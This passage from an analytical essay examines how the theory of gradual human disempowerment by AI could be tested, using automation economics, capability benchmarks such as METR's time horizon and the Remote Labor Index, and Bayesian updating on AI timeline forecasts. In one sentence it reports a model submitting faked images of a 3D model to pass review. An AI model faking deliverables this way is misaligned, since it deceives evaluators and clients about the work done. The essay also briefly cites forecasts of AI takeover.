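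Restrepo reaches a similar result by separating bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which people may continue to do. Once AGI exists and computing is abundant, machines do all the bottleneck work, and labour's share of output tends to zero. Total wages nevertheless stay above their level before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This differs from the wage collapse mostly because Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy with no computing at all, while the collapse is measured from the peak wage. The wage of 1 in the worked example is likewise what workers would earn if they had no machines.

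In Restrepo's account, the transition depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, total wages rise smoothly. If computing is plentiful but better algorithms are still needed, automation comes in jumps, and workers' pay drops suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last of their tasks that it couldn't do before. In both cases, people end up dispensable. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." Striking would then give workers little leverage, even if they had been well paid.

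Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, describe another way average pay can mislead. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks that needs a human as long as any of its core tasks does. Near full automation, the number of such jobs can shrink while pay in the remaining ones holds steady or rises. They also point out that workers' savings help finance automation, a form of dependence the other models leave out. They call the point at which income from machines and artificial labour can pay for further automation on its own "breakaway". Because this threshold is financial rather than technological, people could lose the leverage their savings give them well before or well after AI could do their jobs.

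Figure 1 plots wages, so as evidence for the threshold reading it shows at most that pay may hold up until late in automation. Labour's share of income, the number of jobs that need a person and the power of strikes could all decline earlier.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

A government's reason to look after the workers it taxes presumably weakens gradually as its other revenue grows. How soon this happens depends on labour's share of income, which may stay high for a long time. If a government taxes all income at the same rate, workers' share of its revenue equals their share of output. In the worked example, at 90 percent automation, that share is 55 percent if machines have multiplied and 11 percent if they have not. The tax argument therefore supports early effects only in economies where labour's share falls early.

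Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the argument with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. Autor and Kausik add that monarchs or a few oligarchs often control mineral-rich economies, which typically have low labour shares and poor records of democratic freedom. Their counterexample is Norway, which invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, so it may be the better precedent for countries that are democracies now. However, Norwegians still pay tax on their wages and work for the state, so Norway isn't evidence of what would happen if a government needed neither their taxes nor their labour.

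Rentier states are a problem for the threshold reading. They don't depend on their citizens for taxes but still need human soldiers, police and clerks, and their citizens seem to have less influence than taxpayers elsewhere. If oil is the reason, people can lose some influence even when the state still partly depends on them. Whether oil is the reason is very uncertain, because these countries differ from Norway in many ways besides how they raise money.

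The need for soldiers looks more like a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues note that security forces can refuse orders, overthrow a government or stand by while others overthrow it. Replacing half of them with machines would not remove this danger if the government still needed the other half. The threshold could still come early in the automation of the wider economy, because soldiers, police and intelligence officers are a small part of the workforce and a state could automate their work while most other people still had jobs. A sudden loss of political influence might then appear at 20 or 30 percent on an index of the share of all human work done by AI.

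Some effects may also grow gradually before that threshold. A government has to avoid doing too much harm to the people from whom it recruits its forces. A conscript army comes from nearly every family, but a few thousand technicians could all come from one loyal region or party, so a government that needed only the technicians would have far fewer people to please. Replacing officials may also have gradual effects, because officials interpret rules with some discretion, and people probably lose the benefit of that discretion roughly in proportion to the number of cases that software decides.

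### Why culture is a poor fit for the threshold

Kulveit and colleagues describe one cultural safeguard that could last until late in AI's replacement of human work. Ruinous ideologies tend to die out with their believers, and this should continue until AI systems can sustain an ideology on their own.

Other cultural effects do not depend on such a threshold. AI already affects which ideas spread, because some are easier for it to reproduce than others. The 2025 paper gives the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm small, but the personality spread partly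 because AI could easily reproduce it, at a time when AI had replaced very little human work.

Culture has no obvious counterpart to complementary tasks. A factory that lacks one essential part produces nothing, but AI can influence someone who gets nine-tenths of their news from it even if no human supplies the other tenth. The economic argument for a threshold therefore gives little reason to expect human influence over culture to last until AI does nearly everything.

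### Whether a gradual theory can predict late effects

Critics can object that a theory of gradual disempowerment should predict gradual effects, so the lack of early effects should count against it. If people keep their influence until AI can do almost everything and then lose it within a few years, "gradual" seems to be the wrong word.

"Gradual" can still describe the cause, because a late collapse doesn't require a sudden leap in AI's abilities. In the worked example, automation goes from 90 to 99 to 100 percent, and the wage falls only at the last step. This defense works for wages but is weaker for the hypothesis as a whole, because the evidence on taxes, officials and culture points to some earlier losses.

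Kulveit and colleagues predict one early effect, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect AI to take over a task, employers have less reason to train anyone to do it and workers have less reason to learn it, even if AI can't do it yet. As human skills decline, automation becomes more attractive. Someone who holds the threshold reading and accepts this mechanism should expect training to decline in occupations exposed to AI years before wages do.

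Complementarity may even make some losses happen sooner. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may hasten its dangers, because breaking one link can be enough to break the chain. Jones's examples are attacks on the financial system and the misuse of virology. Institutions may have similar weak links. If AI took over one that the rest depended on, such as command of the police, people could lose a great deal of influence while still doing most of the work.

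A proponent who explains the absence of early effects by complementarity is also predicting that pay for the remaining human tasks should rise as AI takes over the others. If AI did half of all work and that pay had not risen, complementarity could hardly be what was protecting people. But rising pay would be weak evidence for a coming threshold, because wages also rise under business as usual, where they never collapse. In their first years, Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual and baseline AGI scenarios differ mainly in how fast the remaining human tasks disappear. They shrink by 1 percent a year under business as usual and are gone within 20 years in the baseline AGI scenario. A forecaster would have to count the remaining human tasks to tell the two scenarios apart before wages collapsed.

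## Choosing a capability milestone and measuring it

Anyone who counts the tasks that only people can do has to decide when to stop including a task. It could be when a machine first does the task in a test, when the machine becomes cheaper than a person, or when employers stop paying people to do it. These events may be decades apart, so a capability-indexed prediction has to specify which one is its starting point, and that event has to be measurable.

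### Four meanings of substitution

A natural milestone for gradual disempowerment is AI substituting for most cognitive labour. This phrase has at least four meanings, listed here in order of how close each is to a loss of human influence, starting with the furthest.

1. Feasibility: AI could do most cognitive tasks as well as a competent professional, at whatever cost.
2. Cost: AI could do them as well and more cheaply, whether or not anyone has put it to work.
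3. Use: AI actually does most of them.
4. Independence: AI could keep the economy running without people.

The four can arrive in a different order. A company may use AI at a loss, hoping it will get cheaper, and law or habit may keep people working in a sector that machines could already run.

How much work AI does is easy to confuse with how independently it works. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that AI agents at OpenAI do three days' work for every day that its human researchers do. At face value, AI does three-quarters of the research there, and therefore "most" of it. But the company also maintains that humans are "still central to AI development", according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Both can be true if the research would stop without the quarter that humans do. A day's work is also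 an imprecise unit, because agents may run many experiments that nobody would have paid a person to run.

Planned Obsolescence distinguishes three degrees of independence by asking what would happen to a sector if its people or its machines vanished. At "adequacy", the machines could produce at least something without people. At "parity", losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. No major sector has reached even adequacy. Farm machinery has greatly raised yields, but without people output would still fall to zero, as it would have in the year 1000.

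Adequacy is the point at which people stop being strictly necessary, so it is close to what those who warn of gradual disempowerment worry about. It is very hard to observe, because nobody would hand a sector over to machines that could only just run it. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog, thinks AI has probably not reached adequacy in AI research but would not be "totally shocked" to learn that it had.

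### How far the milestone should be from the outcome

A prediction that starts from feasibility needs several further assumptions to get from the milestone to the effect. Suppose the predicted effect is that governments respond less to their citizens. The forecaster must assume that AI becomes cheap enough, that employers adopt it and the law lets them, that displaced people find no other work the state depends on, and that officials act on their new freedom. Philosophers of science call such additions auxiliary hypotheses. If each of the four has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent. The forecaster should then think the prediction more likely than not to fail, and a failure would not show which assumption was wrong.

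If the prediction starts from use, it depends on only the last two assumptions, and the chance rises to 64 percent. It also gives less warning, because the milestone arrives later.

At the other extreme, the prediction is almost true by definition. Someone who rejects the whole theory could still accept that "if labour's share of income collapses, workers will lose economic influence", so the prediction coming true would be no evidence for the theory.

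Whether a milestone is too close to the predicted effect depends on the effect. A collapse in labour's share is a useless milestone for a prediction about workers' place in the economy, but a reasonable one for a prediction about politics, because a state might or might not neglect citizens who earned little. AI use is a reasonable milestone for a prediction about labour's share, because that prediction could fail. In the worked example of complementary tasks, workers still received half of output when machines did 99 percent of the tasks.

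The forum essay *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* recommends milestones closer to the outcome, such as real tasks with economic consequences. Artificial tests are easy to mark, but an AI system can often pass them by methods that don't work elsewhere. The essay adds that forecasters have tended to be too pessimistic about AI progress on artificial tests and were notoriously too optimistic about self-driving cars. A forecaster who uses a test score as a stand-in for real work may therefore start the prediction period years too early.

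### How wording has moved expert forecasts

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers several times about two milestones that ought to be nearly the same. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is the point when someone could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

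The respondents answered as if high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour were very different. In the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined forecast was a 50 percent chance of full automation by 2116, about 70 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. The 2017 paper also found a large gap, with full automation forecast to be 122 years away.

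The order of the questions may explain some of this. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate probably leads people to give later dates. The forecast is also unstable for other reasons, since it was 2164 only a year earlier.

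Both milestones are defined by cost. Respondents to the question about occupations were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as the public's acceptance of human jurors. Leaving out these advantages makes sense in a survey about technology, but it is awkward for a theory about human influence. People exercise influence through juries and parliaments, and machines could meet the definition while every juror and legislator was still human.

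It also matters whether a milestone is set at "most" tasks or "nearly all" of them. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that machines could already do 21.5 percent of the tasks people are paid for. The median forecasts gave even odds of reaching 90 percent within 25 years and 99 percent within 50, so the last nine percentage points would take as long as the previous 68. A milestone at half of all tasks would be high enough to test the incremental reading, and the median respondent expected machines to pass it within ten years. Testing the threshold reading requires a milestone at around 99 percent, which on these forecasts would come about 40 years later.

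### Four requirements

A milestone needs a measure that meets four conditions.

- It is independent of the outcome, so that someone could calculate it without looking at wages, elections or whatever else the prediction is about.
- It is public, so that a critic can check whether AI has reached the milestone.
- The forecaster fixes it in advance, including the version of the test, the required success rate, the AI's tools and budget, and who marks the work.
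- It stays informative at high scores, so that it can still separate a system that has reached the milestone from one that has merely come close.

Measures of AI use tend to do poorly on the first two. If a company replaces half its staff with AI, AI's share of the work rises and employment falls in the same event, so neither can count as a prediction of the other. Company records are also hard to check. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a heavily redacted study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence.

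OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from realistic tasks in many occupations, shows what happens without the fourth condition. Hundreds of experts helped write it. Even so, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that models matched industry experts soon after its release, while AI's economic effects remained muted. A forecaster who had chosen parity on GDPval as the milestone would have had to start counting from then. The test may well have been too easy, but that objection is worth little from someone who raises it only after seeing the score.

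### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a system completes successfully half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the longest horizon among public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026 and finds that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

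To calculate a horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt each task, averages the times of those who succeed, and then has the AI system attempt the same tasks. For each system it fits the curve

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are the values that best match that system's results. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). Raising the required success rate to 80 percent gives a much shorter horizon.

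The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always completed a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems in a row count as a one-hour task, because many people could divide them up.

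As a milestone, the horizon easily meets the independence requirement because it uses no economic data. It is also mostly public. METR releases its analysis code and raw data, but it does not test every model, and a company could reach the milestone with an unreleased model.

Fixing the measure in advance is harder. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR lacked usable human times for 29 percent of the 228 tasks in its earlier suite and used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent. A prediction tied to the growth rate would therefore be more reliable than one tied to a level such as 100 hours,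 unless the forecaster also named the suite and the method.

For example, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessed in March that agents' time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on the sorts of software tasks in METR's suite. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set that includes longer and harder tasks, so it doesn't show whether the guess was wrong.

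The old suite was no longer informative. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because only 19 tasks took people longer than eight hours, and the model could solve 14 of them at least sometimes. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks can fix this, but having people complete them is expensive. The forum essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. At the same hourly rate, having two people complete each of 50 tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year would take 200,000 hours and cost more than $60 million.

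There may not even be 50 such tasks. Cotra observes that people can rarely split a one-hour task, such as finding a bug, but nearly always divide a year-long project among several colleagues. A year-long software project may be mostly a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each. AI agents that could reliably do 80 hours of work might then make progress on projects of any size, although Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because somebody still has to divide the project well. AI may therefore reach a 2,000-hour milestone in practice long before anyone can measure it, or the milestone may turn out to have no clear meaning.

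Multiplying the horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but a forecaster can't assume that each further doubling lets AI do the same amount of additional human work.

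### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the labour market. AI agents receive the client's brief and files for 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay on Upwork. Human reviewers compare each result with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours.

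The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025 and 16.1 percent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

Better models account for only part of the rise. In the July round, the index's developers added a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. They allowed the leading model, Claude Fable 5, $150 per project and the other models $50, because it cost more for the same amount of text. It also attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls interrupted the test. Counting the other 22 as failures would have lowered its score to 14.6 percent. A prediction that uses the index should therefore specify the budget and agent set-up as well as the score.

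It should also specify human reviewers. When the developers tried AI reviewers, the scores were almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Claude Opus 4.8. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

The index is independent of wages and votes, and at 41.3 percent it is still far enough from its ceiling to separate better systems from worse ones. Over a decade, though, it may become less representative, because its projects stay the same while clients change what they buy. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, already finds that demand on the platform is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. An agent that could do all 240 projects in 2030 would be able to do freelance work from the early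 2020s, which may differ from what clients are buying by then.

### How much cognitive work the two measures cover

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Computer and mathematical occupations employ roughly 3 to 4 percent of American workers. If about half of all work is cognitive, these fields make up about 7 percent of cognitive work, and METR's tasks resemble only the part of that work that is self-contained and can be scored by a computer. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

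The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work, but only work that a client hands to a stranger with a complete brief. Most teaching, medicine, management and government isn't organised this way. The score of 41.3 percent represents about 99 of the 240 projects, not 41.3 percent of cognitive work.

The two measures can't be converted into each other. The length of a project is a poor predictor of how hard it is for AI across the index's 23 fields, as the Chinese article notes, although it is a useful one in programming. If human time determined difficulty in every field, agents with a horizon of 27 hours should complete well over half of a set of projects with a median of 11.5 hours.

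Agents perform well below METR's figures in real workplaces, even in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use agents. Udinmwen, citing it, reports that agents complete unaided 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, and pass 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models. Naam compares such company data with the METR trend at the stricter 80 percent success rate. For the best models of September 2026, the trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, implying company estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios are rough because Naam had to infer the METR figure from scores on another index, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

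Part of the gap exists because METR deliberately designs tasks that a new hire could do with no background knowledge, while a company's researchers hand over work that depends on months of shared context. Another part comes from judgement, which is hard to train because nobody can mark it automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. The newest models at least came close to the required standard, while models from a year earlier clearly missed it.

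The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own office work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October scored an average of 65 percent on the marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models tested a month later, including two newer leaders, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The test is demanding and realistic, but it covers a single small organisation.

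None of these measures is enough by itself to show that AI can do "most cognitive labour". A forecaster could require several at once, such as a score of 90 percent on the Remote Labor Index and meeting the employee standard in each of ten named occupations. Each added condition makes it less likely that AI reaches the milestone through a quirk of one test, but also delays the start of the forecast period.

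### When the two kinds of prediction can be told apart

A capability-indexed prediction may behave just like a dated one as long as AI improves at a steady rate. Engineers had the same difficulty when forecasting technology costs. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, it falls as a power of cumulative production, so each doubling of total production to date cuts the cost by the same percentage. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that the two laws are not necessarily incompatible.

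Wright's law reduces to Moore's law when production grows exponentially. Wright's law gives the cost as a·x^(−w), where x is cumulative production. If x = x₀·e^(gt), the cost becomes a·x₀^(−w)·e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a rate of decline of w × g. Nagy and colleagues compared the two laws on historical data in 2013 and found that they forecast almost equally well, because production in most industries had grown roughly exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that the errors of the two laws nearly always had the same sign and a similar size, with Wright's law only slightly more accurate. The forecasts differ when growth in production speeds up or slows down, which is also when it matters whether a government can lower costs by buying more or only by waiting.

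For AI, the date corresponds to time in Moore's law, and capability to production. If the milestone were, for example, a time horizon of 2,000 hours (about one working year), and we ignore the difficulty of measuring it, reaching it from 27 hours would require a 74-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings. That would take about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 43 months at the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025.

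Suppose one forecaster predicts that labour's share of US output will fall below 45 percent within five years of the milestone, and another predicts the same fall by September 2033. The table shows when each prediction would fail if labour's share never changed.

| Growth of the time horizon | Reaches 2,000 hours | Dated prediction fails | Capability-indexed prediction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | September 2028 | September 2033 | September 2033 |
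| Doubles every 7 months | Mid-2030 | September 2033 | Mid-2035 |
| Stops at 500 hours | Never | September 2033 | Never |

At the current rate of progress, both predictions come due at the same time, so the choice between them makes no difference. At the slower rate, the calendar-indexed prediction could fail while the capability-indexed one stays open for almost two more years. The outcomes differ permanently only if progress stops before the milestone, because the capability-indexed prediction then never comes due.

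Errors in measuring the horizon affect the milestone's date less than the doubling rate does. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by about four months at the current rate. The gap between tests and real work matters more. Naam estimates that, for the same model, the METR trend gives a horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally. That is five doublings, so a milestone of 2,000 hours of real work would arrive about 18 months later at the current rate and almost three years later at the slower one. The delay would be longer if, as Naam argues, the gap is widening.

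Forecasters can test capability-indexed predictions against calendar-indexed ones without waiting for progress to slow down, because AI improves faster in some fields than in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. In any given year, AI may have passed the milestone in some occupations and be far from it in others. A capability-indexed theory predicts that pay, training and bargaining power will weaken first in the occupations where AI has passed the milestone, whereas a calendar-indexed theory gives the same date for every occupation and so predicts no order.

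This comparison works for the economy but not for the state, since programmers and nurses live under the same government. To study the state, a forecaster would have to compare countries. Much the same models are on sale in most countries, so a milestone based on what AI can do would barely distinguish them. The forecaster would need a milestone based on how much government work each country had actually given to AI.

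## What a quiet decade would show

The simplest way to test the theory of gradual disempowerment is to wait. In a quiet decade, the theory's own indicators of human influence, such as labour's share of output, would stay on their earlier trend. Afterwards, critics would probably call the theory refuted, and proponents would reply that it was too early to tell. Both could be partly right, because the decade would be strong evidence against the incremental reading but might not be evidence against the threshold reading at all.

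### Updating on ten quiet years

Bayes' rule describes how much an observation should change a person's confidence in a hypothesis. For each hypothesis, it combines how probable the hypothesis seemed beforehand (the prior) with how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true. The result is the posterior, the probability the person should give the hypothesis afterwards.

This example uses three hypotheses, with priors chosen only for illustration: 30 percent for the incremental reading, 30 percent for the threshold reading, and 40 percent for no disempowerment, meaning that people keep their influence no matter how much work AI takes over. The milestone is AI replacing nearly all human cognitive work.

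Suppose a quiet decade has a probability of 0.2 on the incremental reading, since effects should normally appear within ten years but might be late. If there is no disempowerment, suppose the probability is 0.95, since a war or a long slump could still push the indicators off their trend. On the threshold reading, the probability depends on whether AI reached the milestone. If it did not, the probability is also 0.95, because this reading too predicts no loss of influence in those years.

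Now imagine 1,000 possible futures, divided according to the priors. Of the 300 incremental futures, 60 contain a quiet decade. So do 285 of the 300 threshold futures and 380 of the 400 without disempowerment, which makes 725 quiet futures in all. Someone who has lived through a quiet decade is in one of those 725, and the chance that it is an incremental one is 60/725, or 8 percent. The same calculation gives 39 percent for the threshold reading and 52 percent for no disempowerment. As a formula, for any hypothesis H,

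P(H given quiet) = P(H) × P(quiet given H) / P(quiet).

If AI instead reached the milestone early in the decade, the threshold reading predicts a loss of influence before the decade ends, and the probability of quiet falls to 0.2. People may be unsure whether AI reached it, for example because test scores and workplace performance conflict. If the two cases are equally likely, the probability of quiet on the threshold reading is the average of 0.95 and 0.2, which is 0.575.

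| Situation | Incremental | Threshold | No disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decade | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Quiet, and AI did not reach the milestone | 8% | 39% | 52% |
| Quiet, and AI reached the milestone early | 12% | 12% | 76% |
| Quiet, with even odds that AI reached it early | 10% | 28% | 62% |

The incremental reading loses most of its probability in every case, because a quiet decade has a probability of 0.2 under that reading and 0.95 under no disempowerment. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.21, so a quiet decade cuts the odds of the incremental reading against no disempowerment to about a fifth of what they were. People with other priors would get other posteriors from the same ratio.

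If AI did not reach the milestone during the quiet decade, the likelihood ratio between the threshold reading and no disempowerment is 1, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 4. The probability of the threshold reading still rises from 30 to 39 percent, but only because the incremental reading becomes much less likely. A second quiet decade without the milestone would raise it to 42 percent, and no number of further ones would take it past 43 percent or change its odds against no disempowerment.

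"Early" matters because of the lag between the milestone and its effects. If the effects take up to five years to appear and AI reaches the milestone in the eighth year, most of that time falls after the decade ends. A quiet decade would then be nearly as likely on the threshold reading as if AI had never reached the milestone.

An eventful decade would be much stronger evidence than a quiet one. Of the 1,000 futures without the milestone, 275 are eventful, and 240 of those are incremental, so an eventful decade would raise the probability of the incremental reading from 30 to 87 percent. A quiet decade would change that probability less because it was already the more likely result. But anyone who would treat an eventful decade as support for the incremental reading has to accept that a quiet one is evidence against it.

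### When nobody has measured the milestone

In the case with even odds, 150 of the 300 threshold futures reach the milestone early, and only 30 of those are quiet. Of the 150 that don't, about 142 are quiet. After a quiet decade, someone convinced of the threshold reading should therefore lower the chance that AI reached the milestone from 50 to 17 percent, because the expected effects did not appear. Someone convinced that disempowerment will not happen has no reason to change it from 50 percent.

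The two would then disagree about what AI can do only because they disagree about its effects. Reasoning backward from effects to capabilities is valid, but it lets the threshold reading keep most of its credibility. It stops working if the milestone can be measured without relying on wages or elections, since both sides would then have to accept the same result.

### How much depends on the incremental reading's commitment

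These results depend heavily on the figure of 0.2. To see how much, one can assume that AI did not reach the milestone and change only the probability of a quiet decade on the incremental reading.

| Probability of quiet on the incremental reading | Incremental after a quiet decade | Incremental after an eventful decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 63% |

At 0.8, ten quiet years lower the probability of the incremental reading only from 30 to 27 percent. A number that high is defensible. AI might take over very little work in the decade, in which case even the incremental reading predicts very little loss, or institutions might take fifteen years to respond. The 0.2 assumes that AI takes over a noticeable amount of work early enough for the effects to show.

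A proponent who chooses 0.8 because ten years is probably too short to see anything gets less support if something does happen, as the last column shows. This only holds if the proponent chooses the number in advance. Someone who says 0.2 at the start but is free to change it to 0.8 at the end could gain most of the support an eventful decade would give and still avoid most of the loss from a quiet one.

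### Forecasts of when AI will reach the milestone

On the threshold reading, the probability of a quiet decade depends on m, the chance that AI reaches the milestone early enough for the effects to show within the decade. With the values above, that probability is 0.95 − 0.75m. If m is about 43 percent, a quiet decade leaves the probability of the threshold reading at its prior of 30 percent. A quiet decade lowers the probability of the threshold reading if m is higher and raises it if m is lower.

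Forecasters disagree widely about m. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. A company would then rather rely solely on AI researchers than have the best human ones without AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their most important evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, which METR attributes mostly to AI.

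*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the update, disagree mainly over whether AI systems could keep making AI research more productive with a fixed supply of computing power and roughly fixed data. If they could, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent. The dates may differ partly because they are for different milestones, since full automation demands more than the ability to do office work.

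Neither forecast gives m directly. If the decade runs from 2027 to 2036 and the lag is five years, AI has to reach the milestone by the end of 2031. Suppose someone with short timelines gives this a 90 percent chance and someone with long timelines gives it 25 percent. Both start with the priors used above.

| | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI reaches the milestone by the end of 2031 | 90% | 25% |
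| Chance of a quiet decade if the threshold reading is true | 27.5% | 76% |
| Threshold reading after a quiet decade | 16% | 34% |

A quiet decade would roughly halve the first person's confidence in the threshold reading and slightly raise the second's. If both were certain of that reading, the first should give odds of more than 2 to 1 that the decade would not be quiet, and the second should give about 3 to 1 that it would be. In this sense, the confidence that people with short timelines have in the threshold reading depends more on what happens in the next ten years.

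The table assumes that the two people still have only their original forecasts in 2036, but by then they will probably have a good idea of what AI can do. If AI has clearly missed the milestone, the threshold reading survives for both of them, and the first person's forecast of AI progress has failed. If AI reached it early, the threshold reading drops to 12 percent for both. Short timelines make this second case more likely, but they don't change how far the threshold reading drops when it happens.

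Lifland and colleagues are forecasting AI capability, so a quiet decade would not mean that they had wrongly predicted gradual disempowerment. Kokotajlo expects a more abrupt change, with misaligned AI systems probably "running the show in a couple years" unless AI companies slow down substantially. A quiet decade without such a slowdown would be strong evidence against his prediction.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) also made a prediction with a deadline: superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Ten quiet years to April 2035 would be very hard to reconcile with that prediction, but an uneventful 2027 would not refute it. They later explained in a note that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later, so they placed more than half of the probability after 2027.

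These dates also move quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would value above all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. The sharp change came less than three months later. They infer from METR's estimate that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, but even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of reaching that factor by November.

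Others revised their views at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, but also lists many sceptics. Revising a date when new evidence arrives is good forecasting, but it means that anyone who wants a quiet decade to count should write down m at the start. The figure they remember in 2036 may be closer to what happened than the one they started with.

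### Belief in the mechanism and risk by a given date

Someone can become more confident in the threshold reading, which ties disempowerment to a capability milestone, and still lower their estimate of the risk within their lifetime, because that risk also depends on when AI reaches the milestone.

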